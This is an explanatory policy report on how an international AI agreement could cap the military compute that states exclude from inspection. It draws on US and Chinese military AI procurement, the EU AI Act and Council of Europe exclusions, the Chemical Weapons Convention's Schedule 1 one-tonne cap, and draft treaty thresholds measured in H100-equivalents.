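# Limits on Military AI Compute Excluded from Treaty Inspection

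## What an inspection exclusion is and why states want one

An inspection exclusion is a clause in an international agreement that lets a state keep some sites, equipment or activities out of the regular checks the agreement requires. In an AI agreement, the exclusion would mostly cover AI chips (the specialized processors used to train and run AI models) that serve military or intelligence work. No AI treaty with inspections exists yet, but researchers have worked out inspection schemes in some detail, and the armed forces of the United States and China are both bringing commercial AI models into work that neither will want a rival to see.

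"Compute" means computing power. Excluded compute is the AI chips that a state may keep outside routine inspection because of their military or intelligence use. Inspected compute is the chips at declared sites that inspectors can visit. An enclave is a site, or part of one, that is closed to routine inspection.

### Why proposed agreements count chips

AI models are built from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms copy easily and leave little trace. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider chips easier to control verifiably because they are physical objects. They report that the largest models of the time took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create, along with correspondingly large amounts of electricity and floor space. Satellites and spies can find facilities that large but cannot reliably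 determine what the chips are computing, so a state that wants to know needs the cooperation of the state that owns them.

Agreements on AI compute measure training runs and hardware in different units. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and its size is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. A training threshold is the total FLOP above which an agreement forbids a run or requires monitoring of it. Hardware is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match the computing speed of a mixed stock of chips. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

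An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a training run might use 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would take nearly 800 years to reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand chips would take about 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a state has and how fast they are can therefore roughly estimate how much training the state could do, without seeing its code.

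Routine inspections are regular checks of declared sites that require no accusation of a breach. Inspectors might compare the number of chips with the declared number, examine how the chips are connected, and install monitoring equipment. Harack and colleagues also describe hardware that produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the content of a piece of data without revealing it. A neutral data center, built and secured jointly by the parties, could later check the underlying data against the rules without showing it to either side. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on data-center computing within a few years if they made a serious effort.

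Two of their working assumptions make even modest enclaves a concern. They assume that a developer can spread one training run over several data centers with little loss of efficiency, which would let several small closed sites act as one large one. They also assume that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can achieve, which would make a fixed stock of excluded chips more capable every year.

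### What a military would lose by opening a site

Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness they need to prove compliance also makes them less secure. They regard this tradeoff as the central political problem for some agreements, and they expect verification to be far harder in military and intelligence work than elsewhere.

An inspector could learn the tempo of military operations. During the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform from Palantir, in strike missions involving 13,000 targets over 38 days, or more than 340 a day, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose remarks appear in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). If a data center behind such a system used more power in the days before a campaign, an inspector reading its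 power meter might get advance warning of the attack.

The contents of the machines are even more sensitive. A rival who saw the target lists, or the imagery behind them, would know what to move and what to disguise. A rival who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the model behaves, could run it themselves or search at leisure for inputs that fool it. A defender who learned which flaw a cyber tool exploits could repair that flaw. Harack and colleagues think robust agreements on the creation of cyberweapons are infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret.

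States also have reason to keep a site's location secret. Declaring a data center reveals where it is, and one that helps choose targets is an obvious target itself. Harack and colleagues leave data centers in containers as a problem for further research. A military could move these to undisclosed places while some form of monitoring continued. They also advise governments to build AI facilities away from other secret equipment, so that a later inspection exposes less.

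Visits differ in which of these losses they would cause, and most of the room for compromise comes from that difference. Counting sealed racks, for example, would reveal a site's location and scale, but not its model weights or target list.

### What the other side would lose if the site stayed closed

The chips that a military uses to rank targets can also train AI models. If a state agrees to a training threshold while its rival keeps an uninspected building full of AI chips, the state has only the rival's word that no forbidden training run is happening there. Harack and colleagues compare this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but neither can count on the other. They argue that an agreement is unlikely to change states' behavior much if states cannot detect violations.

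An honest state also fares badly, because it cannot show that it is honest. Suspicion can itself be dangerous. Harack and colleagues point out that a state which expects a rival to pull far ahead in power may be tempted to start a preventive war. A closed site also weakens inspections at open sites, because inspectors can learn little from counting chips there if chips can enter or leave the closed site unrecorded.

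Harack and colleagues describe an ideal of "verifiable confidential computing", in which a state could prove that all its computations followed the rules and reveal nothing else. In principle, this would remove the tradeoff between verification and secrecy. But they add that no real system will be perfect, and the approximations they propose still require inspectors to examine the hardware and monitor it continuously, which a military would want to refuse.

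### Classified networks in the United States

On May 1, 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Oracle joined later that day, after the first release. The companies will supply resources for two of the department's classified environments, Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, for "lawful operational use". The department expects the systems to help combine data, follow developing situations and support decisions in combat.

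The same statement gives usage figures for GenAI.mil, the department's official AI platform. In five months, more than 1.3 million personnel used it, wrote tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These figures count people and requests, and the platform also reaches networks below the two classified levels. The department did not publish the number of chips or a list of sites.

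Outsiders see little of these networks even without a treaty dispute. Analysts at Fudan University in China, working largely from US press reports, note that researchers, journalists and even some members of Congress struggle to obtain technical details, and that nondisclosure clauses can keep the companies quiet. They cite reports of a classified Google contract that allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no veto over lawful operational decisions. A treaty could therefore hardly rely on suppliers as informal inspectors.

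### Chinese procurement records

The best public evidence for China is purchasing notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers selected the notices from a larger set using keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves. The requests include decision support at every level of command, help with targeting, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne assets at once over distances above 200 miles. Most budgets were small and most deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests experiments. The notices do not include classified purchases.

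Two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, then looked at language models and chips. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes a unit that in August 2025 wanted a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for translation, document drafting and flight-path analysis. Another unit, in Anhui Province, sought a cyber range, a practice environment for attacks on computer systems, that would work with DeepSeek and other large models. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100 chips, which US export controls cover, for research using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

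In November 2026, the House Select Committee on China and the House Committee on Homeland Security published more records in a joint report (2026). According to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account of the report by the news agency IANS, these include an October 2024 request to run models from the company Zhipu on a military office network, where staff could adapt them, and a January 2026 search for servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen in a command system. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

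This evidence shows interest and some use, but not the scale of that use, which is what a treaty would have to limit. On the assumptions above, sixteen H100s would take about fifty years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The PLA may or may not own many thousands more. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot assess from their documents how widely it uses US chips.

The records suggest that militaries in both countries want compute to run models that companies have already trained. Running a finished model for one's own staff usually takes far less hardware than training a leading one, which favors a small exclusion over a large one. But some training also happens inside defense institutions. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, found military researchers training their own systems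 on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

The boundary of an enclave may also be hard to draw, because military work may share a building or an owner with civilian work that inspectors are entitled to see. In July 2024 a PLA unit tried to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia chips. Several of the Pentagon's eight partners are large commercial cloud providers.

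### Two existing exclusions without bounds

The EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on AI products and services, already excludes military AI. Under *Article 2*, as amended in July 2026, the Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as anyone markets, deploys or uses them exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This holds for any type of entity, so a private contractor enjoys the same exclusion as a ministry. *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble, as copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the EU's founding treaty reserves national security to the member states and that public international law governs defense. The recital's last sentence, reprinted by the German consultancy DATUREX, adds that a system sold for civilian purposes also falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military ones. The boundary of the exclusion is uncertain, because national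 security is difficult to tell from public security in practice, as a commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog warns.

The other exclusion is in the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human-rights organization separate from the EU. By September 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and the EU had become its first party, according to the Council's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*.

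Article 3 of the convention places matters of national defense outside the treaty. Under a separate clause, a party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) interprets the national security clause narrowly, so systems with both civilian and security uses stay covered in their civilian uses. The defense wording comes from the Council's founding statute, and the Council notes that international law still applies to military AI.

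Neither text limits how much a state can exclude, requires it to declare what it is excluding, or provides a way to verify the claimed purpose. That is defensible for a product law and a human-rights treaty, since the bodies that adopted them have no authority over national armies. In an agreement on chips, the same wording would let a government exclude as much compute as it wanted. Officials could call a data center a defense facility, and inspectors could not check the claim because the exclusion would bar them from entering the building.

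### Ways to bound an exclusion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, another possible model, lets states keep some toxic chemicals for protective work and caps the amount. An AI agreement could similarly cap the total excluded compute a state holds across all its sites, at a level that depends on what those chips could train by themselves. To hold a state to the cap, other parties would need an account of chips that move from inspected to excluded inventories, and could watch the perimeter and power supply of closed sites from outside. Inside those sites, the host state, meaning the one under inspection, might allow visits in which it covers equipment and escorts the inspectors. It might also accept an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and displays only an agreed result such as yes or no, or install chips that report their total compute and nothing else. Each measure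 would reduce the host's secrecy, and at some point a government would rather stay out of the agreement than accept another.

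## How the Chemical Weapons Convention caps toxic chemicals kept for protection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 member states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. It lets them keep small amounts of the banned agents for testing, because an army can be sure that its gas masks, detectors and antidotes work only if somebody tests them against real nerve agent. In return, the state has to declare the quantity and let international inspectors into the main sites that make it. This arrangement is the closest working precedent for a declared cap on excluded compute.

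The exception concerns the chemicals on Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled of the convention's three lists. They include nerve agents such as sarin and VX, blister agents such as sulfur mustard, and the natural toxins ricin and saxitoxin. The UK's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero notes in its *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* that they have few legal uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects declarations and carries out inspections.

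### One tonne for the whole country

The rules are in Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in types and quantities that it can justify for those purposes. Protective purposes are those directly related to defense against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year, counting what it produces, takes out of old weapons stocks and receives from other countries.

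The one-tonne limit applies to the combined holdings of a state's army, universities and drug companies, so a government cannot hold more by opening another laboratory or by moving agent from military to civilian ownership. Even below the limit, a state may hold only as much as it needs, so one that needs three kilograms to test protective suits may not hold three hundred.

Without the annual limit, a state could produce many tonnes a year and still keep its stock below a tonne by destroying the surplus. It would then have a proven production line and staff who knew how to run it.

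### Where a state may produce the chemicals

Part VI allows production at four kinds of site.

| Site | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declared and inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility, one per state | All four | The national tonne, plus limits on vessel size | Yes |
| One further protective facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
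| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

The single small-scale facility may not use equipment set up for continuous production. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 liters, and the combined capacity of vessels larger than five liters may not exceed 500 liters. Inspectors verify these limits on their first visit. The limits slow any switch to weapons production, but staff could still make more than a tonne in a year by running the vessels often enough, so inspectors also have to check records and make repeat visits.

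Small laboratories may not work for protective purposes, so armed forces cannot use that allowance. Their output still counts toward the national tonne, and each government has to keep track of it. The UK tracks it through licenses. In 2025, 11 organizations received licenses to produce, possess and use Schedule 1 chemicals, two of them with permission to produce, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Each license limits how much the site may hold at once, and officials visit with experts from the national defense laboratory before granting it.

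### Declarations and inspections

A state must tell the OPCW about a new declared site at least 180 days before work starts there. The state must provide the location and a detailed technical description, which for a single small-scale facility includes an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams. The state and the OPCW also sign a facility agreement that sets out the inspection procedures. The state must also give 180 days' notice of planned changes to the site.

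After that, the state files two declarations a year for each site. The first is a forecast, due at least 90 days before the year begins, of how much of each chemical the site expects to produce and for what purpose. The second is a report on the past year, due within 90 days of its end. It covers what the site produced, used and shipped, the largest amount it stored at any time and the amount left on the last day. It also lists the scheduled precursors used as ingredients in production. An inspector can therefore compare ingredients with output, and one year's closing stock with the next year's opening stock.

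A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead, except for tiny medical shipments of saxitoxin, and both include the transfer in their annual declarations. The OPCW can therefore see when only one government has reported a shipment.

At a state's single small-scale facility, inspectors verify that the state has declared its production correctly and that the total stays within one tonne. At the smaller declared sites, they check that staff make only the declared chemicals, that the quantities fit the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted any agent. How often inspectors visit depends on the risk a site poses.

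These rules also apply to military sites. The UK's single small-scale facility is at Porton Down, home of its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The UK may keep nerve agent there but must admit OPCW inspectors, who visited in 2025. The military exclusions in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention contain no comparable limit or right of inspection.

### The record since 1997

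The OPCW (2023) counted 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries. Nine were single small-scale facilities, 18 were protective facilities with the 10-kilogram limit, and one served research, medical or pharmaceutical work. At least 15 of the countries therefore had no single small-scale facility and could make no more than 10 kilograms a year for protection, one percent of the one-tonne ceiling.

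The number of inspections has been steady. There were still 28 facilities at the end of 2024, and inspectors had visited 11 of them (39 percent) that year, using 229 inspector-days, or about 21 per visit (OPCW, 2025). They also visited 11 facilities in 2010 (OPCW, 2011) and 11 in 2018. At that rate, a site would be inspected about every two and a half years. Porton Down has been inspected every second year since 2015.

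By early 2023 the OPCW had carried out 345 inspections of Schedule 1 facilities. The most recent 55 produced no "uncertainties", its formal term for unresolved questions about compliance. In 2018 one of the 11 inspections ended with a lesser problem, an issue that required further attention, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019). The convention also provides for monitoring these sites with instruments, but the OPCW has not done so. Since 2017 inspectors have occasionally brought a handheld chemical analyzer as a safety tool while they check inventories. The OPCW therefore relies on paperwork and visits, and does not monitor sites between inspections.

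Of the 24 states with declared facilities, 21 submitted their forecasts for 2026 on time, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). The 21 include the United States, China, India, Pakistan and Iran, so rivals with little trust in one another submit advance production plans for their most sensitive chemical sites to the same office.

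The OPCW's public reports do not give the amount each state holds. Inspection reports are confidential, and India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention describes them as highly protected documents. The published figures are small. By the end of 2018, all the states that once had chemical weapons had withdrawn a combined 2.913 tonnes from their stocks for permitted purposes, and the total was the same at the end of 2024. The six international transfers in 2017 totalled less than a third of a gram.

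A limit in tonnes means little if a government hides undeclared stocks elsewhere. Syria's initial declaration, after it joined in 2013, left out a production facility, four research facilities and work on six chemical agents. Syria added them in later amendments, after questions from an OPCW assessment team. Of the 26 issues the team raised, 19 remained open at the end of 2024, and the OPCW says they involve large quantities of potentially undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The convention lets a member demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but none did so in 2024.

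### What an army could do with one tonne

Part VI sets the one-tonne ceiling without explaining it. The usual justification is that one tonne is more than any defensive program needs and too little to matter in a war between armies. The convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility uses the same figure, excluding plants with a capacity below one tonne, according to the text reproduced by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

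A tonne is tiny compared with the old arsenals. The eight states that declared chemical weapons had 70,494 tonnes of the most dangerous category, and the United States alone had nearly 28,000. If all 193 members held their full tonne, the total would be less than 0.3 percent of the declared stocks. A tonne would fill about 340 artillery shells, judging by two 155-millimeter shells that the United States destroyed in 2018, which held 5.9 kilograms of agent between them. One American plant destroyed more than 46,000 mustard-filled munitions that same year.

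A tonne of VX contains about 100 million lethal doses, based on common estimates that around 10 milligrams on the skin kills an adult. No attack could kill nearly that many people, because most of the agent would land on the ground, break down or drift away, and soldiers with masks and suits would survive much of the rest. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a tonne of sarin released from an aircraft over an unprotected city would kill between a few hundred and about 8,000 people, depending on the weather.

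The description of the permitted stockpile as "militarily insignificant" holds up reasonably well for war between prepared armies. But the same amount could be used to massacre civilians, and a few grams are more than enough for an assassination. The negotiators accepted these risks so that states could develop working gas masks. Anyone setting a cap on excluded compute would likewise first have to decide which danger it should prevent, because a cap low enough to stop one kind of misuse may be far too high to stop another.

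### Adding the Novichok agents

Novichok agents are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed late in the Cold War. In March 2018 attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Schedule 1 did not list these agents at the time. The convention's general ban covered any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, but the one-tonne ceiling and the declarations in Part VI applied only to listed chemicals. A state could therefore have kept Novichok agents for claimed protective purposes without counting them toward the ceiling.

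Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed an addition to the list, and Russia proposed others. The member states approved changes on November 27, 2019, and these took effect on June 7, 2020, about 18 months after the OPCW had evaluated the first proposal. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set out the transition. Sites that already worked with the new agents could continue, but had until October 2, 2020 to declare any work planned for 2021. The OPCW would inspect previously undeclared sites as soon as possible. The ceiling stayed at one tonne, and the new agents counted toward it.

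The ceiling is set by weight, regardless of potency. Published data on Novichok agents are scarce, but some accounts describe certain ones as several times more toxic than VX. A tonne of such an agent would count the same as a tonne of mustard, which is far less lethal. This simplification is tolerable for a list of closely related poisons, but AI chips differ much more widely in speed. If a cap counted chips without weighting them by speed, a state would benefit from filling its allowance with the fastest model available. The H100-equivalent unit avoids this problem as long as the parties keep its conversion factors up to date. If a revision took 18 months, the next generation of chips could arrive first.

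### What carries over to AI chips

Several features of Part VI would transfer to an AI agreement with little change. The agreement could set one national total covering every enclave, so that a state could not raise its limit by splitting its chips among several agencies. It could limit both how many chips a state keeps in enclaves and how many it moves there each year. It could require a state to name its enclaves and limit their number, as the convention does with the single small-scale facility. Governments could also divide the national total among agencies by license, as the UK does with Schedule 1 chemicals, and report the sum.

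Reports from both the sender and the recipient of a transfer would also be useful, though the chemical record shows that such reports agree less often when trade is larger. For 2023, both governments declared 28 of the 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals. Trade in the less dangerous chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 is much larger, and the two governments' figures showed discrepancies for 567 (70 percent) of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold. AI chips sell in the millions, so their trade is more like trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals than in Schedule 1 chemicals.

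The convention also offers a political precedent. States that would never open their whole defense establishment to inspection have accepted visits to one building inside it, because the visits have a narrow purpose, which is to check quantities. Counting the chips in an enclave would be a similarly narrow task.

### Where chips differ from chemicals

Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no civilian market. The Convention's one-tonne limit covers everything a country holds, and an army has no large legal stock to draw more from. AI chips, by contrast, are ordinary commercial goods, and excluded compute would be a small part of a country's total. A state could exceed its cap by moving chips in from a commercial data center, without building a secret factory. The AI cap therefore depends on inspections outside the excluded sites far more than the chemical cap depends on inspections of ordinary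 industry.

Another difference is that a laboratory uses up the agent it sprays on a protective suit, while a chip that finishes one training run can start another the next day. A limit on the number of chips therefore does not limit the total computation they perform over time. On the assumptions given earlier for the H100, a thousand chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about nine and a half months and could then do it again. A true counterpart to the convention's annual limit would restrict the total FLOP that an enclave performs in a year, which inspectors cannot establish by counting hardware. Unlike a chemical agent, a trained model can also be duplicated by copying a file, so a forbidden model could run on many other machines.

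A tonne of sarin is no more lethal today than it was in 1997, so negotiators could set the Convention's cap once and keep it even when they added new agents. Chips, however, become more useful as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a fixed stock of chips could do after five years what would have taken 32 times as many chips at the start. A cap on excluded compute would therefore need regular review, and each review would reopen an agreement that governments had found hard to reach.

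The timing of inspections would also have to change. A visit every two and a half years may be enough for a small chemical site whose limited equipment slows any attempt to build an arsenal, but a large enclave could finish a forbidden training run within weeks. Inspectors could not detect the run afterward by examining the chips, whereas they can identify a chemical from a sample.

The largest difference between toxic chemicals and AI compute may be how much armed forces need. The convention bans chemical weapons, so a lawful army needs nerve agent only for testing and training, and a few kilograms are enough. Most states with declared chemical facilities chose to stay far below the one-tonne ceiling, so it restricted them little. An agreement on AI training would probably leave most military AI legal, and a platform with as many users as the US Department of War's GenAI.mil needs far more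 hardware than a test laboratory would. A compute cap low enough to prevent forbidden training might therefore restrict work that commanders rely on daily.

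## Writing a cap on excluded AI compute

The effect of a cap on excluded compute depends on what its drafters count, when they count it and which sites they include. The closest model in existing law is the set of national ceilings on AI chips that the United States wrote into its export rules in January 2025. A detailed draft treaty from November 2025 is stricter and has no exclusion for military compute.

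### What to count

Counting chips is the simplest method, since an inspector could do it by walking along the racks. But a plain count ignores differences in speed between chips, which H100-equivalents account for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the rated speed of one H100. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward AI far beyond human abilities.

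US export controls use a related unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip performs each second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast, but its TPP stays about the same. A state therefore gains nothing by choosing one number format over the other when it declares a chip's speed.

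Neither unit measures memory, which limits how large a model a group of chips can hold. Under the MIRI draft, a cluster would therefore count as large if it exceeded either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues consider speed more important, but include memory to prevent illicit training spread over many small clusters.

Electrical power is more useful for checking a declaration than for setting the limit. Inspectors might measure it without entering the building, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the demand of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. But newer chips tend to do more work per watt, so a cap in megawatts would allow more compute with each generation of hardware.

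Whichever unit they choose, drafters also have to define an AI chip. Scher and colleagues find no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft covers any sufficiently fast cluster that someone could configure for AI. That could include a military supercomputer used only to simulate weapons.

### National ceilings in the US Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, exempted most sales to 18 allies and partners and kept its strict controls on China and other countries of concern. Every other country received a ceiling of 790 million TPP on the chips it could have installed under ordinary licenses from 2025 through 2027. In H100-equivalents, that is

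790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,924.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded this to 50,000 advanced chips per country. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

A country could hold far more compute than its ceiling. Data-center companies that passed a security review had separate allowances that did not count toward the national total, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). By 2027, one such company could have 5.064 billion TPP in a single country, or about 320,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times the national ceiling. Another exception let each buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100-equivalents, without a license. Exceptions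 like these would make a cap on excluded compute largely ineffective.

The US government never enforced the ceilings. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The announcement did not repeal the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, later reviewed the matter, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In February 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House a final rule meant to rescind parts of it, but withdrew that rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

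The episode shows that officials can define a national ceiling in TPP and count licensed sales against it. It is weaker evidence that states would accept such a ceiling on themselves, because the United States imposed these ceilings on other countries and set none on its own chips.

### No military exception in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict AI training. Article IV forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller ones need none. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. To get approval, a developer must let the treaty's technical body review all its code and training data under supervision. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing.

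In their comments, Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses. They set the upper threshold slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They chose a lower threshold that hobbyists would be unlikely to cross by accident.

Article V requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. States have 120 days to move their chips there and submit a register of each cluster's location, chip types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. They must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

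The comments on Article V explain why the limit is 16. Sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 percent of the rated speed. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that fewer than 100 would be hard to find.

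None of the draft's 15 articles exempts military or intelligence compute. Article IV lets the technical body make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Article VII comes closest to accommodating the military by allowing different checks at sites that are sensitive for national security. Such a site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits.

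Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring. They still consider it necessary to verify that military and intelligence sites are not doing forbidden AI work, and they worry that other states might see the lighter checks as unfair. If no available method gives enough assurance, Article VII requires the operator to switch the chips off. Article IV could be even harder for a military to accept. An army that wanted to train a targeting model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body and get written approval from a rival's inspectors.

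In their Oxford report on verification, Harack and colleagues assume only that even very sensitive uses of AI may have to be governed, so negotiators could still exclude some of them. The MIRI draft rules out such exclusions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes a system for monitoring the compute that states use to develop military AI, rather than excluding it. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that compute tracks specific risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally, which research has yet to confirm.

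An exclusion could also apply to all small-scale computing, whoever owns the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, focuses on uses of thousands of AI chips for several months and excludes smaller activity. Under such a rule, a military could keep its small systems private without claiming special status, but it would have to open its large ones to inspection.

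The amount of excluded compute an agreement can tolerate depends on its training threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set thresholds, forbidding training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Chips that could reach the lowest limit in a week would need about 19 years to reach the highest.

### Limiting chips held or hours used

A cap can limit the stock of excluded chips or the time they run. The natural unit for time is the chip-hour, one H100-equivalent running for one hour. At 40 percent of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, a million chip-hours is about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

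A limit on use alone would be dangerous. An allowance of one million chip-hours a year would let a state run 114 chips continuously, or own 100,000 chips and run them for ten hours. A state with 100,000 chips that decided to ignore the limit could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days at the same 40 percent. Its breakout time, the time it needs to produce a forbidden model after deciding to break the agreement, would be shorter than most inspection procedures.

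A cap on the number of chips also limits their use, because 1,000 chips cannot run for more than 8.76 million chip-hours in a year. Drafters could also cap chip-hours below that maximum to leave less room for training. But inspectors can count chips by looking, whereas they would need meters or special chips to verify hours. An annual allowance might also run out during a war, when a government would be least willing to switch its computers off.

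### National totals and the number of enclaves

A cap on each site does not limit a country's total excluded compute unless the number of sites is also capped. The MIRI draft lets clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside declared facilities and sets no national total for them, so a thousand such clusters could hold 16,000 H100-equivalents. The draft forbids owners from networking these clusters, or from rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Scher and colleagues also expect few loose chips to remain once authorities have registered the larger clusters. That may be true of privately owned chips, but a government could deliberately build many small clusters.

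A national total closes this gap, and the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals works the same way. Drafters may still want to limit the number of enclaves, because a foreign government can watch three sites far more closely than three hundred. The MIRI draft lets its technical body order states to move their chips into fewer places. It also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of leaving an airport with scheduled international flights.

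Armed forces have good reasons to resist consolidation. A few declared enclaves would be easy targets, and chips on ships or at forward bases cannot stay at a fixed address. One compromise would be to reserve a small part of the national total for mobile systems, whose positions states would not have to report.

### Links between sites

If a state can connect its enclaves, limits on individual sites do little to restrain training. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines holding them exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on the same task. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than 25 gigabits a second, so ordinary users would not exceed that limit.

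A limit on connection speed may not stay effective for long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, considers exempting data centers that are too small for large training runs. It warns that progress in distributed training could make small clusters useful in combination. A ban on joint training at any connection speed would stay effective longer, but inspectors could not enforce it just by checking the cables.

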